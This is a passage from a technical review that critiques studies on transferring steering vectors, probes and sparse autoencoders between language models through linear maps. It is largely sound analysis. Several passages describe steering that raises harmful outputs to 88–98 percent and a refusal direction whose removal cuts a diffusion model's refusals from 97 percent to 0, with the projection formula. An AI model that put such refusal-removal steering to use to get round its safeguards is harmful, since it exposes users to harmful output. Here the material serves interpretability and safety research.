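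The other four concepts are harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. Their contrasts are pairs of prompts, such as one asking the model to pretend to be happy and one asking it to pretend to be sad. The steering vector is the first principal component of the differences between paired hidden states, the direction along which those differences vary most. Huang and colleagues added these vectors at 6 to 14 layers and chose strengths from 0.5 to 20 by hand for each concept and pair of models. A classifier counted harmful outputs on 50 questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the two emotions.

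The fairness measure is hard to interpret, so the averages below exclude it. It counts how often the words "women" and "female" appear in 50 descriptions of a patient with sarcoidosis, and a lower count scores better. One transferred vector lowered Llama2's figure from 98 percent to 20 percent. This scores better than the native vector's 56 percent, although a balanced set of patients would be closer to 50 percent.

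The map is ordinary least squares without an offset. In the notation of the previous section, with the averages left in,

$$M = \Big(\sum h_B h_A^\top\Big)\Big(\sum h_A h_A^\top\Big)^{+}$$

where the plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse inverts the matrix along the directions that the anchor texts cover and returns zero along all others, so the formula gives an answer even with very few texts.

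### Results with the concept's own texts

When the anchor texts were those for the concept being steered, the transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the native ones. Without steering, Llama2 gave the AI coordination answers an average probability of 30.06 percent. Its native vector raised this to 75.18 percent, the vector from Qwen2 to 73.11 percent, and the vector from Llama3.1 to 74.95 percent. The table averages the published results over all concepts and model pairs.

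| Average rise over the unsteered model | Native vector | Map fitted on the concept's own texts | Map fitted on another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the concept's answer, seven concepts (percentage points) | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini score, seven concepts (0 to 10) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Harmful outputs (percentage points) | 93 | 93 | 50 |
| Happiness score (0 to 10) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
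| Fear score (0 to 10) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Huang and colleagues report that only 4 of 216 cases failed, meaning that the steered model showed the concept less than the unsteered one. Their results table has 216 entries, but only 108 are transfers, and the rest include unsteered models and native vectors. Ten of the 108 transfers score below the unsteered model, four of them on the probability measure.

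In all ten cases where a transferred vector fell below the unsteered model, the target's native vector did too. For example, Llama2's own vector for myopic reward lowered the probability of the myopic answer from 74.64 to 73.27 percent, and the two transferred vectors lowered it to 73.04 and 73.62 percent. This overlap would be surprising if the transferred and native vectors were merely similar vectors from different models.

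### Why this result was nearly guaranteed

Suppose there are fewer anchor texts than the source model has dimensions, and that the source states are linearly independent. Least squares then has enough freedom to reproduce every target state exactly, so $M h_A = h_B$ for each text. The source's mean difference is a weighted sum of these same source states. With $n$ texts on each side, every text with the concept has weight $1/n$ and every text without it has weight $-1/n$. Because a linear map preserves weighted sums,

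$$M\,\Delta\mu_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{with}} M h_A - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{without}} M h_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{with}} h_B - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{without}} h_B = \Delta\mu_B$$

The transferred vector is the native vector. Huang and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their formula.

Two texts in three dimensions are enough for an example. Let the source state be $(1, 1, 0)$ for a text with the concept and $(1, -1, 0)$ for a text without it, and let the corresponding target states be $(5, 0, 2)$ and $(1, 4, 2)$. The formula gives

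$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which reproduces both target states. The difference between the source states is $(0, 2, 0)$, and $M$ sends it to $(4, -4, 0)$, which is exactly the difference between the target states.

The target states in this example were arbitrary. Any other six numbers would have given a different matrix that also sends the source difference to the target difference, so the transfer would succeed whether or not the two models were related. The matrix may also be useless for other texts. Its third column is zero because neither text used the third source coordinate, so a text with the source state $(1, 1, 50)$ gets the same predicted target state as the first text.

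The formula would return the native vector even if the target states were shuffled among the texts with the concept, and separately among the texts without it. It would fit the wrong pairs exactly and still give the same result, because shuffling within each group doesn't change that group's average.

The experiments appear to meet the condition on the number of texts. The datasets Huang and colleagues list range from 128 entries for harmfulness to 1,000 each for hallucination and sycophancy. They do not specify whether an entry is one text or a contrasting pair, but even 1,000 pairs would be 2,000 texts, fewer than the 3,584 dimensions of the narrowest source model. The states must also be linearly independent, which is likely when every text asks a different question.

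If the fit were perfect, native and transferred vectors would give identical probabilities. The published probabilities differ slightly, by a median of 0.2 percentage points and a maximum of 2.1 over the 42 transfers for the seven mean-difference concepts. Rounding could account for this, as could the cutoff below which a pseudo-inverse treats a direction as absent. The same explanation fits Huang and colleagues' finding that transferred vectors beat native ones in 31 of 42 comparisons for these concepts. Each comparison includes two transferred vectors and one native vector, so if all three were the same apart from noise, a transferred vector would come out best about 28 times. In the published figures, a transferred vector comes out best 27 times, with one tie.

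For harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, the argument holds only approximately. The first principal component is also a weighted sum of the differences between paired states, but its weights come from the source model. An exact map turns it into a sum of the target's own differences with the source's weights, while the target's native component has its own weights. The two sums are close if most pairs differ in a similar way in both models. Even if they are not close, the transferred vector is made up entirely of the target's own responses to the concept's texts.

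### More texts do not remove the problem

With more texts than dimensions, the map can no longer reproduce every target state. Let $r_i$ be its error on text $i$, and let $c_i$ be $1/n$ for texts with the concept and $-1/n$ for the rest. The transferred vector then misses the native one by

$$\Delta\mu_B - M\,\Delta\mu_A = \sum_i c_i\, r_i$$

Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with anything one can compute linearly from the source states. That is, for every vector $w$,

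$$\sum_i (w^\top h_{A,i})\, r_i = 0$$

If a probe $w$ in the source model gives exactly $1/n$ for each text with the concept and $-1/n$ for each text without it, then $c_i = w^\top h_{A,i}$ and the miss is zero. The mean difference then transfers perfectly, even if the map predicts the hidden states of individual texts badly. Otherwise, only the part of the labels that the probe can't predict contributes to the miss.

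Researchers mostly build steering vectors for concepts that a linear probe can detect. A map fitted by least squares on texts labelled for such a concept will therefore usually carry the mean difference from one model to the other well, whatever the sample size. Testing for a more general relation between the models requires fitting the map on other texts.

### Maps fitted on another concept's texts

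Huang and colleagues ran such a test by fitting each map on texts for a different concept from the steering vector's. Least squares could then no longer reproduce the native vector by construction, and the differences between native and transferred vectors grew. On the probability measure, the median difference from the native result rose from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, and the largest rose from 2.1 to 17.6. The 17.6-point difference was for corrigibility in Llama2, where the native vector raised the probability from 63.80 to 91.20 percent and the vector from Qwen2 raised it only to 73.58 percent.

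The paper reports 17 failures in 216 cases, but its published results show 22 failures in 108 transfers. In 15 of the 22, the native vector had improved on the unsteered model, so the failure came from the transfer. No failures of this kind occurred with maps fitted on the concept's own texts.

Most transfers worked. On the probability measure, transferred vectors gained 10.0 points, compared with 11.7 for native vectors. Some transferred vectors were stronger than native ones. In Llama2, the two for AI coordination reached 79.02 and 80.40 percent, compared with 75.18 percent for the native vector. The pseudo-inverse keeps only what lies in directions that the anchor texts cover, so much of what makes these vectors work must lie in directions that the other concept's texts also cover.

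The similarity of the texts probably helped. The texts for all seven mean-difference concepts are two-choice questions, and the hidden states come from the last token of each. A map fitted on the texts of another of these concepts was therefore fitted on the same kind of states that define the vector. Several of the concepts also concern how an AI system behaves toward people, and happiness and fear both use emotional scenarios. Huang and colleagues do not list which concept supplied the map for which vector, so readers can't check whether closely related pairs transferred better. Their test is harder than fitting the map on the concept's own texts but easier than fitting it on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker, whose maps are fitted without concept texts, found that transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the native effect.

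The losses were larger on free-form text. The average gain in the GPT-4o mini score fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and 16 of 42 transfers scored below the unsteered model, compared with 6 when the map came from the concept's own texts. One reason may be that the model has to produce many tokens in a row from altered hidden states to write an answer, whereas choosing between two answers depends on a single prediction.

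The change is clearest for harmfulness. The classifier marked 0 percent of outputs as harmful for unsteered Llama2 and Qwen2 and 4 percent for unsteered Llama3.1. Vectors transferred with the concept's own texts raised this share to between 88 and 98 percent. With another concept's texts, the share was between 32 and 64 percent for five of the six transfers and 94 percent for the other, from Qwen2 to Llama2. With 50 questions, the standard error of each share is at most 7 points, so sampling noise can't explain the drop. Shorter vectors are not a good explanation either, because Huang and colleagues chose the strength again for these transfers. For the transfer from Llama2 to Qwen2, for example, the strength rose from 4 to 20, but the share of harmful outputs was still only 42 percent. A map fitted on other texts must have turned these vectors partly away from the directions that affect harmfulness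 in the target model.

### Whether the maps for different concepts are alike

Huang and colleagues argue that the successful transfers worked because maps fitted on different concepts are nearly the same matrix. For three of the ordered model pairs, they used three measures to compare the maps for the seven mean-difference concepts with one another and with a random matrix.

| Measure | Maps for different concepts | Learned map and random matrix |
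|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (1 means identical) | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Average difference in eigenvalues or singular values | 0.07 to 1.76 | 51 to 56 |
| Norm of the difference between the matrices | 28 to 574 | 3,832 to 4,117 |

This comparison is misleading because the random matrix has much larger entries than the learned maps. A 4,096 by 3,584 matrix with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution has a norm of about $\sqrt{14{,}680{,}064} \approx 3{,}831$, which is almost exactly the lowest distance in the last row. Any two matrices with small entries would be much closer to each other than to the random matrix.

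The published distances also allow a rough estimate of how similar the learned maps are to one another. Between a learned map and an unrelated random matrix, the squared distance is about the sum of their squared norms. The distance for the pair Llama2 and Qwen2 is 3,855, so the norm of the learned maps is about

$$\sqrt{3{,}855^2 - 3{,}831^2} \approx 430$$

Two unrelated matrices of that norm would be about $430 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 608$ apart. The maps for different concepts are 574 apart, so the cosine similarity between their entries is only about 0.1. This estimate assumes that the random entries are standard normal, as their norms suggest. The distances for Llama3.1 and Llama2 give nearly the same result.

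The other measures are consistent with this. Structural similarity is a score for comparing images, and its formula contains constants that push it toward 1 when the matrix entries are small. Eigenvalues and singular values describe how much a matrix stretches vectors, but not where it sends any particular direction.

Maps with such different entries can still send a given steering vector to similar places. The anchor texts hardly vary along some source directions, so the coefficients for those directions are noisy and can dominate the norm of the matrix. But they barely affect a vector that has only a small component in those directions. The steering results are therefore better evidence of a shared map than the similarity scores.

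Huang and colleagues also plotted the differences between paired hidden states with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbors together. Llama3.1's points look like a flipped version of Qwen2's, which the researchers take as a sign of a common linear map. However, t-SNE uses only the distances between points, so a flipped or rotated plot fits the data equally well. Each plot's orientation is therefore arbitrary and can't reveal a flip between the models.

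### From Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B

Another experiment transferred a harmfulness vector from a model with half a billion parameters to Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion. At its most effective strength, the vector made 54 percent of the small model's outputs harmful. In Qwen2-7B, it made 86 percent harmful according to the paper's text and 88 percent according to its figure, a difference of one output on 50 questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that a weak model's vectors can control a stronger model.

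The map in this experiment was fitted to the harmfulness texts themselves. Qwen2-0.5B has 896 dimensions and there are at most 256 texts, so the map can again reproduce the larger model's states on those texts exactly. The transferred vector was then a weighted sum of the larger model's differences between harmful and harmless texts. Qwen2-7B's native vector reached 88 percent, so a near copy of it would be expected to reach 86 or 88 percent. The 54 percent measures how strongly the small model responds to its own vector and has little bearing on how the larger model responds to a vector rebuilt from the larger model's states.

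Some of the other concepts, such as hallucination with 1,000 entries, have more texts than the small model has dimensions, so an exact fit is no longer possible. Huang and colleagues report that the vectors for these concepts also had more effect on all three larger models as the strength increased. But they again fitted each map on the concept's own texts, so the argument about larger samples applies. A test of whether small models can supply vectors for large ones would need a map fitted on other texts.

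### Transfer without a map

Huang and colleagues also moved vectors without a map between Llama2 and Llama3.1, whose hidden states have the same width. In 10 of 14 cases, the probability of the concept's answer was lower with the unmapped vector than with no steering. In 13 of 14, the probability with the unmapped vector was between 44 and 57 percent. For corrigibility in Llama3.1, the probability was 81.58 percent without steering, 90.05 percent with the native vector and 48.11 percent with the unmapped vector. Each question has two answers, so results near 50 percent suggest that the unmapped vector disrupted the model so much that it was close to guessing. In the cases where an unmapped vector seemed to help, the unsteered probability was well below 50 percent.

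Multiplying the vectors by a random matrix gave similar results, between 36 and 60 percent, but this is a weak control. If the matrix had standard normal entries, it made each vector about 60 times longer, and adding a vector that long would disrupt almost any model. A random vector with the same length as the native vector would have been a better comparison.

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried an unmapped transfer between more distant models. A masked diffusion model writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of producing one token after another. In one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, they computed the mean difference between 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and 128 harmless ones, and scaled it to a length of 1. They then removed this direction $v$ from every hidden state:

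$$\tilde h = h - (v^\top h)\, v$$

This reduced LLaDA's refusals on 100 harmful instructions from 97 percent to 0. A direction computed from English prompts also reduced refusals on Chinese prompts, from 97 percent to 1 percent. The LLaDA direction had no measurable effect on refusals or on a classifier's safety ratings when applied without a map to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model.

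A difference in coordinates is enough to explain this result, which Shnaidman and colleagues interpret as a sign that diffusion models represent refusal in a way specific to their architecture. In Llama 3's hidden space, a direction from an unrelated coordinate system is close to random, and removing a random direction from a state with 4,096 entries removes on average 1/4,096 of its squared length. Their unmapped direction did nothing because removing a direction only removes the state's component along it. The unmapped vectors of Huang and colleagues did damage because adding a long vector moves a hidden state a long way whatever the vector's direction. Testing whether LLaDA and Llama 3 encode refusal differently would require fitting a map between them on other texts and removing the mapped direction.

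*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that transfer can work without a map. Inserting hidden states from a model trained on one language directly into a model trained on another shifted the second model's predictions toward related meanings, most strongly in early and intermediate layers. This effect would be hard to explain if the models' coordinates were unrelated. Models with the same architecture and the same random initial weights might keep partly matching coordinates through training. Repeating the experiment with different initial weights would show whether the agreement comes from shared initial weights or from what the models learned.

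## Affine maps between two sizes of the same model

Maps fitted on ordinary text are a better test than maps fitted on a concept's own texts, which can transfer that concept's steering vector even between unrelated models. Chen and colleagues fitted maps on ordinary text between a smaller and a larger model in three families: Pythia (70M and 160M parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B). The models in each pair have the same tokenizer and similar training data, so this is about the easiest case for a map. Chen and colleagues then used the maps to transfer whole hidden states, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. Probes transferred well on most datasets, but the autoencoders needed further training, and steering vectors worked mainly for languages that are common on the web.

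### Training the two maps together

The anchor texts were the first 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. Chen and colleagues cut each sample to 512 tokens, or to 128 for Gemma to save compute. This gave at most 92 million tokens for Pythia and GPT-2 and 23 million for Gemma, or about 10,000 Gemma tokens for each coordinate of the 2B model's hidden state. They trained the maps on the data twice. They think one pass would probably have been enough, but they don't report results with smaller samples.

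They chose where to join the models by running SVCCA on a small sample of tokens, starting from a more or less arbitrary layer of the smaller model. SVCCA first reduces each set of hidden states to its highest-variance directions to remove noise. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, whose coordinates correlate most strongly. It repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Stretching or rotating either space doesn't change these correlations, so the score measures how closely an affine map could relate the two layers. The score weights every retained direction equally, whereas squared error gives more weight to high-variance directions.

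The best match was sometimes at a different relative depth. For example, the state of Pythia-70M after 3 of its 6 layers best matched that of Pythia-160M after 4 of its 12.

Let $\mathrm{up}(h_A) = M h_A + b$ be the map from the smaller model to the larger one, and $\mathrm{down}(h_B) = N h_B + c$ the map back. For each token, training minimizes

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{up}(h_A),\, h_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{down}(h_B),\, h_A\big) \\ & + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{down}(\mathrm{up}(h_A)),\, h_A\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{up}(\mathrm{down}(h_B)),\, h_B\big) \end{aligned}$$

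where MSE is the squared error averaged over coordinates. The terms without $\alpha$ reward accurate prediction in each direction. The terms with $\alpha$ penalize the maps for failing to undo each other. Chen and colleagues tried several strengths, settled on $\alpha = 1$, and report that the penalty made the maps more faithful.

In the earlier example of two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a round trip through separate least-squares fits shrinks every value to 64 percent of its size. With the penalty at $\alpha = 1$, both coefficients rise from 0.8 to about 0.96, and a round trip keeps 92 percent. If the correlation is only 0.2, the coefficients rise from 0.2 to 0.79. The penalty therefore makes the maps shrink weakly shared directions much less, but it also makes them less accurate. In the second case, the squared error is 1.31, which is worse than the error of 1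 from always guessing the average.

### Predicting text with half of each model

To test the maps on whole hidden states, Chen and colleagues ran one model up to the layer where the two models are joined, translated its state, and used the other model's remaining layers to predict the next token. They also translated a model's state into the other model's space and back, then ran the original model's remaining layers. The table gives the average prediction loss on held-out web text, where lower is better.

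| Set-up | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Smaller into larger | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Larger into smaller | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Smaller, up and back down | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Larger, down and back up | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the hybrids come close to the original models and that the smaller model is the bottleneck. This fits GPT-2, where the small-to-medium hybrid does as well as GPT-2 small alone, but it fits the other pairs less well. Gemma 9B alone has a perplexity of about 11, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Gemma 2B's perplexity is about 12, and the 2B-to-9B hybrid's is about 27. The 2B model's own later layers achieve a much lower loss from the same hidden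 state, so much of the useful information in that state is either lost in the map or ends up in a form that the 9B model's later layers can't use. In the June 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that small and large models learn similar representation spaces. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), makes the same main claims but changes "similar" to "highly similar". The Gemma losses support the preprint's weaker wording better.

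A better affine map may exist, because Chen and colleagues trained theirs to minimize squared error on hidden states rather than prediction loss. Balogh and Jelasity note in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that researchers normally train a stitching layer on the task itself. Chen and colleagues avoided this because it would have meant running gradients through the later halves of both models. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), matching hidden states directly can be too strict a test, since it ignores which subspaces the later layers use, while training on outputs can be too lenient. In an extreme case of such leniency, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. Chen and colleagues' maps were not trained on the task, so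 a hybrid that predicts text fairly well is better evidence of shared structure than a task-trained one with the same loss.

### What a near-perfect round trip proves

One affine map takes Gemma 2B's hidden state into the 9B model's space, and a second maps it back. When the 2B model continues from the result, its loss rises only from 2.52 to 2.53. This test doesn't run any of the 9B model's layers.

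As with cycle consistency, a useless map could pass the round-trip test. Suppose the upward map appends 1,280 zeros to each of the 2B model's 2,304-entry states, to match the 9B model's width, and the downward map deletes them. The round trip would be perfect, with a loss of exactly 2.52, but the 9B model couldn't use the padded vectors. A near-perfect round trip therefore shows only that the upward map preserves the information the 2B model uses and that the downward map can recover it, and the training loss directly optimizes for this. The one-way loss of 3.28 is the relevant evidence on whether the 9B model can use the translated state.

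The round trip from the 9B model is more demanding because it maps 3,584 coordinates to 2,304 and back. It raises the loss from 2.36 to 2.66. The 2B-to-9B hybrid's loss is higher still, at 0.92 above the 9B model's. Every state that the upward map produces lies in a space of at most 2,304 dimensions, but the round trip shows that a loss of 2.66 is possible with states in that space. The restriction to that space therefore explains at most 0.30 of the 0.92. The rest arises because the upward map sends the 2B model's states to the wrong points within the space. In the other families the restriction explains even less, at most 0.15 of 0.85 for Pythia and 0.04 of 0.31 for GPT-2.

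### Rewriting a sparse autoencoder for the larger model

As noted earlier, an SAE transferred through both maps is equivalent to a single new SAE in the larger model, and its weights can be worked out directly. The original SAE computes a list of feature activations $f$ and reconstructs the hidden state from them:

$$f = \sigma(E h_A + e), \qquad \hat h_A = D f + d$$

Each row of $E$ is the detecting direction of one feature, each column of $D$ is its writing direction, and $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Substituting $N h_B + c$ for $h_A$ gives

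$$f = \sigma\big(E(N h_B + c) + e\big) = \sigma\big((EN)\, h_B + (Ec + e)\big)$$

and applying the upward map to the reconstruction gives

$$\hat h_B = M(Df + d) + b = (MD)\, f + (Md + b)$$

These are the equations of an SAE for the larger model, with weights $EN$ and $MD$ and offsets $Ec + e$ and $Md + b$. The detecting directions follow the probe rule, and the writing directions follow the steering rule. The formula requires no retraining and works for any number of features.

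The limit on rank still applies, however many features the SAE has. In the Gemma pair, $N$ has 2,304 rows, and every row of $EN$ is a weighted sum of them. At least $3{,}584 - 2{,}304 = 1{,}280$ independent directions in the 9B model's space are therefore perpendicular to all the detecting directions, so moving a hidden state along any of them changes no feature's activation. Similarly, every writing direction is a weighted sum of the 2,304 columns of $M$. If the 9B model uses a direction outside these subspaces for a concept that the 2B model lacks, the transferred SAE can't detect or reconstruct it.

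Without further training, the transferred SAEs are much less accurate than the originals. The table gives the share of variance that each SAE fails to reconstruct, and the rise in prediction loss when its reconstruction replaces the hidden state.

| Measure | Pythia 70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, original SAE | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
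| Unexplained variance, transferred SAE | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Rise in loss, original SAE | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Rise in loss, transferred SAE | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues offer the limit on rank as a partial explanation. The round-trip losses suggest that it explains more for Gemma than for the other families. Translating the 9B model's states down and back up without an SAE raises the loss by 0.30, and the original SAE raises the 2B model's loss by 0.50. The sum, 0.80, is close to the 0.85 increase with the transferred SAE. For GPT-2 the two increases sum to only 0.12, compared with 0.96 for the transferred SAE, and for Pythia they sum to 0.51, compared with 2.16. Losses need not add exactly, but these gaps are large. A likely cause is that the translated states differ from those the SAE was trained on, so it activates the wrong features or gives them the wrong strengths.

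### Using the transferred SAE as a starting point

A transferred SAE can still save compute as the starting point for training a new one. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from transferred weights and from random weights. The transferred start needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to reach around 90 percent explained variance, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. The "50%" in their abstract is the top of this range. Feature directions also changed less during training than they did from a random start, which suggests that many features started close to their final directions.

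Fitting the maps takes little computation by comparison. Chen and colleagues estimate $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations to fit them and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for a full training run of a Pythia-160M SAE with about 32,000 features on four billion tokens. For much smaller SAEs, fitting the maps takes more computation than it saves. All these figures are for hidden states that are already stored, so they leave out the computation needed to run the language models.

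They also leave out the compute needed to train the smaller model's SAE, which is $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for a full run. If a research group wants SAEs for both models, saving 30 to 50 percent on the larger one reduces the combined compute by roughly 18 to 30 percent. If it wants only the larger model's SAE and has none for the smaller model, training the smaller one first takes more compute than training the larger one from scratch. Even with a 50 percent saving, the total would be $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations instead of $1.2 \times 10^{17}$. The method is therefore most useful when someone has already trained and released an SAE for a smaller model in the same family.

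Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and again found that training was faster from the transferred start. In both families, the curves they fitted fall slightly less steeply with compute from a transferred start than from a random one, so the advantage shrinks as training continues. The new SAE also inherits dead features, which never activate, from the smaller model's SAE. They compared the transferred start only with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the speedup comes from the smaller model's features and how much from simpler advantages, such as starting with offsets that match the average hidden state.

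### Probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M

Chen and colleagues tested the probes on eight binary text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested both dense probes, which use the whole hidden state, and sparse probes, which use only a few SAE features.

In the simpler test, Chen and colleagues trained dense probes on Pythia-70M's hidden states, then applied them to Pythia-160M's states mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over the datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. The maps were trained on general web text, and training the transferred probes didn't require running labelled examples through Pythia-160M. The circularity in Huang and colleagues' results therefore can't explain this success.

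Each sparse probe used between 1 and 50 SAE features, chosen because their average activation differed most between the two classes in Pythia-70M. The SAE was then transferred to Pythia-160M, and the same features were read off there. With its original weights, the probe did better than one based on random features for most datasets, but poorly on those about programming languages and natural languages. After its weights were retrained on the same transferred features, it nearly matched probes built on an SAE trained for Pythia-160M. The pattern was the same for GPT-2. The features evidently still carried most of the information needed to separate the classes, but their activations had changed enough to make the old weights less accurate. Retraining fixes this but requires labelled data from the larger model, which transfer was supposed to avoid.

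### Language steering in Gemma

For steering, Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma answer English prompts in each of 20 other European languages. As described earlier, the steering vector is the mean difference between tokens of the other language and English tokens. They scaled it to length 1 and used it to set the hidden state's component along the vector $v$ to a fixed value $\bar z$:

$$h' = h + (\bar z - v^\top h)\, v$$

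Here $\bar z$ is the average of $v^\top h$ over tokens in the desired language. After transferring $v$ with the steering rule, they rescaled it to length 1 and recomputed $\bar z$ in the target model. This requires running some text in the desired language through the target, but the test of the map is still fair because that text is used only to compute $\bar z$, a single number, and not the direction.

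They used 163 prompts, none of which asked for a reply in another language, and measured the percentage of replies that a language detector assigned to the right language. Without steering, it was 0 or 1 percent for every language. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
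| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

The averages for the 9B model make the transfer look better than it was. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the 9B model's own (native) vectors worked only 7 to 9 percent of the time, while the vectors transferred from the 2B model worked 53 to 69 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues score transfer as the ratio of transferred to native performance, capped at 1, so these four languages get the full score. The map did produce useful directions for them, but the native vectors are a poor baseline there. In the ten languages where the native vectors worked at least 20 percent of the time, they averaged 58 percent and the transferred vectors averaged 20 percent.

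Transfer from the 9B model to the 2B model is easier to judge, because the 2B model's own vectors worked at least 19 percent of the time in every language. With transferred vectors, the success rate fell by at most 6 percentage points for German, French, Spanish and Dutch, but it fell from 72 to 6 percent for Hungarian and from 50 to 0 percent for Latvian.

Languages that appear more often in OpenWebText tended to transfer better. The anchor texts may contain too little text in rarer languages, such as Latvian, to determine the map along the directions that distinguish those languages. But the models also learned from less text in these languages, so the two models may represent them less similarly. Adding Latvian text to the anchor texts and refitting the map would separate the two explanations.

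Chen and colleagues also learned new maps between the chat versions of the two Gemma models and used them to transfer vectors for formatting instructions. No transferred vector worked better than the native one. Vectors from the 2B model mostly had little effect in the 9B model, even for instructions where the native vector worked well. Instructions about upper and lower case were generally the easiest to transfer from the 9B model to the 2B model. Some of the vectors came from only about ten pairs of prompts, so noise in the vectors may explain part of the failure.

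### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues tested which SAE features keep their effect on predictions after being transferred between models. For every token in both models, they multiplied the feature's activation by the amount its writing direction adds to the score of the token that actually comes next. They then correlated the two models' results across tokens. A correlation near 1 means that the transferred feature is active on the same tokens as the original and supports the same predictions.

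An automatic test divided the features into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote sentences so that the grammar and punctuation stayed the same while the subject matter changed completely. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that is active on the last comma of a list is active in both sentences, so it counts as structural. A feature for food is active only in the original, so it counts as semantic. The division is rough because the rewriting usually keeps a word like "but", which makes a feature for that single word count as structural.

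In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Pythia and Gemma showed somewhat similar patterns. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings and keep a similar core for grammar. The experiment can't test this directly because every transferred feature comes from the smaller model. A failed transfer shows that the map loses one of those features, but gives little evidence about what else the larger model represents.

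A simpler explanation, which Chen and colleagues also mention, is frequency. Structural features are active on far more tokens, so they account for more of the variance, and preserving them reduces the map's squared error more. A geometry feature affects the error only on the few pages about geometry. Frequency would also explain why German transferred and Latvian didn't. The correlation for a rarely active feature is also noisier, because it depends on a handful of tokens. That noise alone could push the correlations of some semantic features toward the extremes.

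### Features that regulate confidence and attention

Some features in GPT-2, called entropy features, affect how confident the model's predictions are rather than representing a topic or grammatical pattern. An entropy feature writes a large vector, mostly in directions that have almost no effect on the scores of individual tokens. This vector makes the hidden state longer, so the normalization before the final layer shrinks everything else in it, and the predictions become less confident. Chen and colleagues found two such features in GPT-2 small. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, both still had large activations and wrote mostly in the directions that barely affect token scores in the larger model.

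An attention-deactivation feature pushes an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, toward the marker at the start of the text. Heads often attend to this marker when they have nothing useful to copy, which effectively switches them off. Chen and colleagues found one such feature in GPT-2 small and transferred it to GPT-2 medium. There they found a head that attended less to the marker when they removed the feature's contribution, as in the smaller model. The transferred feature had the opposite effect on another head, a result they describe as somewhat mysterious.

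This is weak evidence for a general rule because it rests on three features in a single pair of models. The attention result is the weaker of the two because GPT-2 medium has 224 attention heads in the layers after the joint, and a search through that many could find one with the expected response by chance. Repeating the search with randomly chosen features would show how often this happens.

### Other model families

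Chen and colleagues did not test maps between model families. They list this as a limitation, along with the shared tokenizer and the use of general web text. Tokens often don't line up between families, and the training data also differ.

Tedeschini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, extended the approach to Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, using affine maps, SAEs and anchor texts aligned to handle the different tokenizers. He reports that its hybrids lose about as much performance as hybrids of models from the same family, and that the one from Llama-3 to Qwen-2.5 is especially coherent. But Chen and colleagues' one-way hybrids had losses 8 to 39 percent higher than the model that finished the computation, so a hybrid could perform as well as those and still predict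 text much worse than either of the models it combines.

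## Steering large models with directions found in small ones

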